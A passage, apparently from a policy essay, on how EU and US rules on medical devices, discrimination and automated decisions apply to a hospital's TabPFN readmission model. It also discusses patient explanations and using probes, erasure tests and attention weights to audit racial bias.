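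The Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make devices for internal use without an independent assessment if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Because high-risk status under the Act depends on that assessment, a hospital that ran TabPFN on its own discharges might avoid the Act's strictest duties.

### Explanations for patients and regulators

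An American patient who gets no call from the nurse may never learn that a score existed. Federal law requires lenders to send adverse action notices but has no equivalent requirement for medical care. Patients can request the records a hospital used to make decisions about them. Those records may include the score, but they don't have to explain how the model produced it. Some states go further. Texas, for example, requires providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care.

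European patients have only somewhat stronger rights. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers the uses the Act lists by name, not medical devices. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions could apply if the nurse phones exactly the patients above 25 percent, because the decision would then draw strongly on the score, as in the SCHUFA case. But missing a phone call probably doesn't affect a patient as seriously as the rule requires. The rule would more likely apply to a model that decided who got a place in a rehabilitation program.

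A hospital can still voluntarily give patients a useful explanation, such as "We are calling because you have been in hospital three times this year and your kidneys are weaker than before." This explanation is short and accurate, and a patient can discuss it with a doctor.

An HHS investigator looking into a complaint would want error rates and calibration by race, sex and age, the hospital's reasons for using each protected attribute, and a record of what it did about the risks of discrimination. A device regulator would also want to know how the system changes over time. Both the FDA and the AI Act allow developers to get some changes approved in advance. A company that refreshes its context rows every month should include those refreshes in the plan it submits for approval, with limits on how far accuracy and group differences may drift before it stops using the new rows.

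### Where internal analysis could help

Internal analysis is most relevant to the duty to mitigate discrimination. Hospitals often record patients' race, so they can train a probe without guessing race from names and addresses, as lenders do. Suppose an ordinary output audit shows that the readmission model underestimates risk for Black patients. An erasure test could help show whether the low scores depend on a representation of race that the model forms from ZIP code and insurance type. The hospital could then compare remedies, such as removing those columns, adding better measures of illness, or erasing the race direction, and check each against patients' later health. If the label is causing the problem, changing the outcome column will help more than any of these remedies.

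The attention weights might also help clinicians review a score. With TabPFN v2, the hospital could show a doctor the few past patients who received the most attention. The doctor might notice that they all had a complication the current patient does not have. But the weights do not explain why those patients received the most attention, and showing their records raises privacy problems. No current FDA or EU rule requires hospitals to show them. Single neurons, like those Knauer and Rodner studied with emergency-department patients, would be even less useful to a doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient.
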